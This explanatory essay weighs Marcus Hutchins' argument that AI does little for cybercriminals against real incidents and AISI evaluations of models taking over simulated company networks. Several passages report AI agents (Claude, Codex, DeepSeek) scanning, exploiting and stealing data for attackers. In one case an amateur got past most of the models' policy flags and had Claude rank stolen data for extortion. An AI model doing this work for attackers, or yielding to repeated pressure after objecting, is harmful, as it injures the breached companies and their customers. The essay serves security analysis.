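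He was more surprised that when a few applicants opened the tests on their work computers, their employers' leading EDR products raised no immediate alarm. Alerts came only after the products' makers had added the addresses of the group's servers to their rules. Hutchins suspects that the malware escaped notice because it was written in NodeJS and Python. Malware authors seldom use these languages because ordinary computers need extra software to run programs written in them. Developers have that software and use it all day, so the malware looked like part of their work. The group also disguised its code with a commercial tool that honest developers use to protect theirs.

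This weakens the argument from common techniques, because a technique can be common either among criminals or among programmers in general, and only the first kind is likely to get malware detected. A model that tends to write ordinary code might even help malware go unnoticed on a developer's computer.

It is much less clear that AI deserves the credit. The coding tests installed BeaverTail and OtterCookie, two malware families that predate the evidence of AI use, and Hutchins had no insight into how they were first written. The evidence of AI use is strong only for the two new tools, which were still in development, and weaker for the loader. Help Net Security's *With AI's help, North Korean hackers stumbled into a near-undetectable attack* states that the group's "vibe-coded malware" often escapes EDR, but the malware that did so may have been written largely by people. The case does show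 that malware in a developer's usual languages is hard to spot, whether people or AI wrote it.

OpenAI also described a smaller role for its models than the report's headline findings suggest. It told Expel that a few accounts had asked for help with things like servers, password recovery and software faults, which people can have legitimate reasons to ask about. It called this "limited ChatGPT usage" and said its models had refused or redirected the more openly malicious requests. But OpenAI has an interest in playing down misuse, and it could see only the use of its own products. The group also used Cursor, an AI coding tool, whose maker blocked the user after Expel reported the activity.

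HexagonalRodent's operators were also not ordinary beginners. Other North Korean groups used the same malware families, so the group could probably have got malware from colleagues without AI. It had the time and money to invent companies, and it registered one of them in Mexico. Measuring the uplift from AI would require knowing what the same operators, possibly 31 people, would have achieved with the malware already available to them. Hutchins' data can't show this, though his remark to WIRED implies that they would have achieved much less.

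### Where evasion still matters

Hutchins' theory holds up best for closely monitored targets. Against a company with well-configured EDR and a quick response, a beginner's malware still has to avoid looking malicious, and a model's usual techniques may not be enough. Walton had already acknowledged the exception in the April interview, saying that quickly made AI malware might do its job "in an environment that doesn't have detections in place".

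Many companies are closer to that exception than one would expect from their security budgets. In September, MalwareTech wrote that many of them run security products with only the default rules. In his view, the most common failure is that EDR detects the attack and raises an alarm, but the company doesn't react in time. Even malware that is easy to detect can then succeed. The need to evade detection limits attackers only when someone is watching and ready to act, which isn't the case in many networks and most homes.

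A beginner who robs individuals may therefore get by with poor malware, but he still has to persuade people to run it and turn what it steals into money. HexagonalRodent, which had state backing, used AI for much of the persuasion.

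## When AI does more than write code

A critic can agree with Hutchins that writing code was never what limited cybercriminals and still reject his conclusion. AI agents now find weak points in companies' systems, break in and move through networks, which criminals used to do by hand. If a shortage of people who can do this work limits cybercrime, agents could increase the number of attacks without improving anyone's malware.

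Hutchins' own account of ransomware is compatible with this, since he thinks criminals could automate the takeover of a network but haven't bothered to. With an agent, they wouldn't have to build the automation themselves. In the April interview that Finch transcribed, Hutchins' colleague Aaron Walton described a hacker who had used Claude against Mexican government bodies. Walton said that most of the flaws the hacker exploited were already public and the victims could have patched them, and that Claude mainly helped by letting one person do the work of a team.

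*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), by researchers at Google DeepMind, proposes a way to find the stages of an attack where AI matters most. The researchers drew on more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, picked out seven typical kinds of attack, and looked for stages that take a lot of resources but could take few with AI. Hutchins uses the same bottleneck reasoning, but the framework applies it to every stage.

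Lorenzo Cavallaro, a computer scientist at University College London, told MIT Technology Review that he expects attacks to become more common and more effective. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that criminals were already using general-purpose AI in their operations, but left open whether attackers or defenders would gain more from it.

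### Taking over a simulated network

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested whether models can take over a network without human help. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* covers a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026 and offered only to selected organisations. The main test was a 32-step takeover of a simulated company network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all the steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

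The simulation made the attack easier than it would be in a well-run company. The model began with access to the network, nobody was defending it, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks, but said it couldn't tell whether the model would succeed against strong defences. The test is good evidence about the model's ability to take over a network, but it didn't cover initial access, evasion or monetisation.

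A few weeks later, a newer version of Mythos Preview took over the first simulated network in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview also completed a second simulation, which involved industrial equipment, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had finished that simulation before.

AISI also measures progress by the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability, based on how long the tasks would take a human. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than the new trend predicted.

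### What a takeover costs

Hutchins drew a different lesson from the first Mythos Preview result, emphasising that the best hacking model available had failed 70% of the time on an undefended network that AISI had made vulnerable on purpose. AISI allowed each attempt 100 million tokens, the fragments of text by which developers charge for their models. Hutchins put the cost of an attempt at $2,500 to $12,500, which corresponds to $25 per million tokens the model reads and $125 per million it writes. At a 30% success rate, he put the cost of each successful takeover at roughly $8,000 to $42,000, and wrote that a criminal could easily hire several people for that.

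At those prices he is right. AISI thinks a person would need 20 hours, so the prices work out to between about $400 and $2,100 an hour.

But his estimate is probably much too high. An agent resends the record of its earlier work to the model at every step, and developers charge far less for text that the model has recently processed. LLM Wiki's *Frontier AI Cyber Capabilities*, a summary of AISI's tests, gives a cost of about £65 (under $90) per attempt with Opus 4.6. Anthropic's list price for Mythos Preview was five times that of Opus 4.6, which suggests about $450 per attempt. This estimate is rough because the two models may have used different mixes of new and repeated text.

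| Version of Mythos Preview | Cost per attempt | Successes | Cost per takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, at Hutchins' prices | $2,500–12,500 | 3 in 10 | $8,300–41,700 |
| Newer, at Hutchins' prices | $2,500–12,500 | 6 in 10 | $4,200–20,800 |
| First, scaled from Opus 4.6 | about $450 | 3 in 10 | about $1,500 |
| Newer, scaled from Opus 4.6 | about $450 | 6 in 10 | about $750 |

A takeover that costs $1,500 works out to $75 per hour of human work it replaces, and one that costs $750 works out to less than $40. People may still be cheaper in some countries, but the difference is no longer large enough to settle the argument. The failed attempts also had some value, because a criminal could continue from where the model got stuck. But active defenders would presumably make the model fail more often, which would raise the cost of each success.

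flyingpenguin, the blog that criticised Hutchins over breakout times, objects that criminals couldn't buy Mythos Preview at any price, since Anthropic had given access to only about forty organisations. It argues that the right comparison is with cheap models anyone can get. Its main example is a test by AISLE, a security company, in which all eight open-weight models tried could reproduce a discovery that Anthropic had used to show off Mythos. One of them cost 11 cents per million tokens, so AISI's whole budget for an attempt would have cost $11.

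The objection is sound, but the example shows little about takeovers. Finding a software flaw is one task, while AISI's simulation had 32 steps, and no model before Mythos Preview had finished it. A low price doesn't help a criminal who needs a whole network if the model never takes one over. Many criminals need much less, however, and records of what they have done with ordinary models are better evidence than either price.

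### The amateur who breached 14 companies

In June 2026, the security researchers at OALABS published the records of one such attacker. He had broken into a server owned by a friend of the researchers and was using it to attack other companies with Claude Code and, to a lesser extent, OpenAI's Codex. The owner copied the attacker's files before removing him. *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* describes more than 1,000 sessions and breaches of at least 14 companies. The attacker used Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex, which were at least a generation behind the best models at the time.

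The attacker's instructions were often as vague as "recon this", according to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies*. The agents worked out the rest. Safeguards hardly slowed him down. Claude flagged nine policy violations in all those sessions and Codex flagged one, and he got past most of them.

| Stage | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Code | Claude wrote programs to exploit the flaws it found |
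| Infrastructure | The attacker used other people's servers and a stolen copy of Claude |
| Initial access | He breached at least 14 companies |
| Data theft | The agents collected data and passwords |
| Operational security | It failed: he revealed his name, his location and his home internet address |
| Monetisation | The logs confirm no income |

He revealed his name when he asked Claude to edit his CV. Claude also estimated what the stolen data might be worth and ranked the victims in a report titled "Goldmine". The agents objected most often at this stage, though he eventually got a list of ways to make money, including extortion and selling access. Nothing in the logs confirms that any of them worked.

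This is a more direct counterexample to Hutchins' claim about novices than HexagonalRodent, because no state was backing this attacker. OALABS judged his skill from his prompts. An expert in a hurry might also type "recon this", but would be unlikely to hand over his CV. The attacker did have some resources. His files contained several stolen copies of Claude, so he had a way to get into other people's servers, although Claude may have helped with that too.

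The missing income fits the bottleneck argument. If he couldn't turn access into money, his fourteen breaches earned him nothing. But the victims still had to deal with the breaches, and an attacker doesn't have to collect ransoms himself if he can sell his access to a crew that does. If agents let many amateurs supply that access, they would ease any shortage of it that limits the established crews.

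Hutchins didn't discuss the case in his September essay, where his main example of an overhyped AI attack was PromptLock, the university prototype. flyingpenguin is right that the omission matters, because OALABS had three months earlier published an account of a real intrusion that included the attacker's prompts.

### A hundred websites at $50 each

After Hutchins' essay, Satter (2026) reported on a larger campaign for Reuters in *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars*. Snorre Fagerland of the security company NorForge had observed the Chinese-speaking hacker behind it. From 25 September, the hacker used AI agents to attack more than 1,200 shopping websites. By mid-October the agents had broken into sites belonging to more than 100 companies, including the tractor maker Deere. The hacker's instructions were fewer than 100 Chinese characters long, and a successful break-in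 typically took the agents around 23 hours.

Fagerland estimated that the agents, which seemed to run on DeepSeek and Claude Code, had used about $5,000 worth of tokens. That is roughly $4 per site attempted, or $50 per site breached when failed attempts are included. Hutchins' lowest figure for Mythos Preview is 160 times as much.

However, a website is usually much less valuable than a company's whole network. SharkNinja, which makes home appliances, said that the hacker had reached only a separate site with product support information. Deere had no indication that anyone had accessed sensitive information, and Reuters couldn't establish how much data the hacker took. The campaign is strong evidence that agents make initial access easier, at least on websites, but it is only weak evidence about how much money hackers can make from that access.

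It also counts against Hutchins' prediction in April that models would probably stop improving before they could replace a human operator. He said "there's always going to need to be a human operator in the loop". Fagerland had assumed that hacking agents needed some supervision, but he changed his mind after watching these agents. He was impressed by how they had broken into one large company after finding no weakness in its main application. He told Reuters it was "not script kiddie stuff", using the hackers' term for amateurs who run other people's tools.

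Other criminals came closer to making money. One of the hackers Fagerland watched stole a large collection of credit card details. In September, the security company Gambit described break-ins by AI agents at 25 companies, in which the thieves took at least 600,000 card records.

Extortionists have also used agents for parts of their work. Help Net Security's *Attackers turn to AI for help identifying files worth stealing* covers a suspected ransomware operator who used Claude Code while breaking into six organisations in late June. In the three cases that Gambit examined for that report, the attackers used AI for tasks including picking out valuable business information, which helps them profit from stolen data as well as steal it. eSecurity Planet's *Russian-Speaking Hackers Used Cursor AI in Attacks on Seven Companies, Report Says* (2026) describes criminals who used the coding tool Cursor,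 which reportedly sped up their search for weaknesses and their attempts to get in.

### Skill still matters

*Keep going bro, you've got this*, from Cisco's security research group Talos, examines a wider range of attackers through prompt histories and other files that they had accidentally left exposed online. Talos concluded that an attacker's existing skill largely determines what AI can do for them. Beginners could produce working malicious tools but struggled to improve them or do much with them.

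One operator who understood little about programming used an AI model to build a tool for flooding websites with traffic. He already seemed to control nearly 2,000 hijacked Android televisions. When he asked for changes, the model's replies began to include objections, which he had to keep overcoming with further prompts. Another user, with some security experience but less skill at programming, used AI to try about 1.9 million passwords against a site, and none worked.

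A French-speaking attacker did better. Talos rated him a beginner-to-intermediate programmer but a more experienced intruder. He used AI to turn published research on a software flaw into a system for stealing passwords and source code. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that he scanned 9,180 machines and collected material from 54, or about 0.6%. He had also built tools for sending bulk email and checking the balances of cryptocurrency wallets, so he had thought about how to make money.

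The most skilled operators used AI to automate whole operations. One group's system, Hephaestus, could handle everything from researching a victim to maintaining long-term access without a human operator. It compromised several organisations, mostly in Southeast Asia. Talos classes Hephaestus as a toolkit for professional security testing, though it couldn't always tell testers from criminals.

These findings support Hutchins' view that experts get more out of AI than beginners do. They fit less well with his claim that AI only lets experts work a little faster. That was his experience when he tested AI on malware, but automating an entire intrusion saves far more labour than writing one program faster.

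Talos' sample consists of people careless enough to expose their files, so it may leave out many of the best attackers. We also can't tell from the files what the same people would have done without AI. The OALABS attacker achieved more than most of Talos' beginners, so results don't depend only on skill.

### Can criminals get the strongest models?

In April, Hutchins argued that criminals lack the money, computing power and researchers to build anything like Mythos. He didn't think they would get such a model "unless we give them to them". He also dismissed the products criminals had made for themselves, saying that using WormGPT, a chatbot sold for hacking, was like trying to paint a house with a toothbrush.

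Developers soon began to supply stronger models. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports AISI's view that the recent gains weren't confined to one family of models. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* repeats a point made by sceptics of the alarm over Mythos, that GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos on a range of hacking tests, yet its launch caused no catastrophe. This favours Hutchins' argument, but OpenAI runs GPT-5.5 on its own servers, so it can watch for misuse and close accounts.

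Nobody has that control over open-weight models, such as the Kimi models from the Chinese company Moonshot. One of the researchers at OALABS thought that less restricted models such as Kimi could probably do everything the amateur had got from Claude and Codex. AISI found that the gap in hacking ability between open-weight models and the best closed models was smaller than the six to ten months it had measured in 2025, though it warned that open-weight models might take longer to match the jump to Mythos Preview.

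Hutchins' claim is still literally true, because developers release these models themselves, but it offers little reassurance once they do. Open-weight models may not be able to take over a defended network, but the OALABS attacker carried out 14 breaches with models that were already out of date.

Criminals can also steal access to AI. The OALABS attacker used a software developer's copy of Claude, and some of the people Talos studied appeared to be using companies' hijacked AI accounts. In July, Axios reported that underground markets were selling jailbroken models and AI hacking services. Hutchins cites the underground market as the reason criminals don't need AI to write code, but that market now also helps supply them with AI.

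### Hutchins' replies and ratings

In response to the alarm, Hutchins argues that AI-run attacks are still extremely rare. He wrote in September that every attack involving AI makes headlines, while ordinary phishing isn't news. He had seen no widespread use of AI in the manual part of intrusions, and promised to be the first to warn people if major AI attacks arrived. He is probably right that AI-run attacks were a tiny share of all attacks, even after October. He estimates that an empty server connected to the internet can receive hundreds of thousands of automated break-in attempts a day with no AI involved.

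However, the number of known cases isn't a reliable measure of how common such cases are. OALABS, Talos and Fagerland all learned what they did because attackers made mistakes, and more careful attackers would have left less to find.

He also argues that basic defences stop AI attackers as well as human ones, because AI automates techniques that defenders already know. Companies can limit what each account may do, separate parts of their networks, protect stored passwords and automatically disconnect a computer after a serious alarm. AISI gives similar advice. Deepwatch's *Active Exploitation, AI-Orchestrated Attacks, RCE, Session Hijacking* describes an attack in which the AI tried to break in by itself but could not get past login barriers. The attacker then broke in manually, using what the AI had learned about the targets.

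This reply is good advice to companies, but it doesn't show that AI adds little to what criminals can do. Many companies neglect the basics, as Hutchins himself complains, and cheap agents would let criminals attack more of them.

Hutchins concedes part of this. In his September essay, he suspected that AI was currently better at attack than defence. An attacking agent usually gets a clear signal of whether a step worked, while a defending one must sort through alerts and avoid disrupting the business. If criminals adopted sophisticated AI attack systems on a large scale, he wrote, "all bets are going to be off" for companies that rely on AI to respond to intrusions.

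In April he had rated the threat of AI malware from current models at three on a scale from one (business as usual) to ten (the end of the world). He gave "maybe a five" to models released over the next two years, and Walton gave the threat a six. The question was about malware, so an agent that breaks into a website without using any might not have counted.
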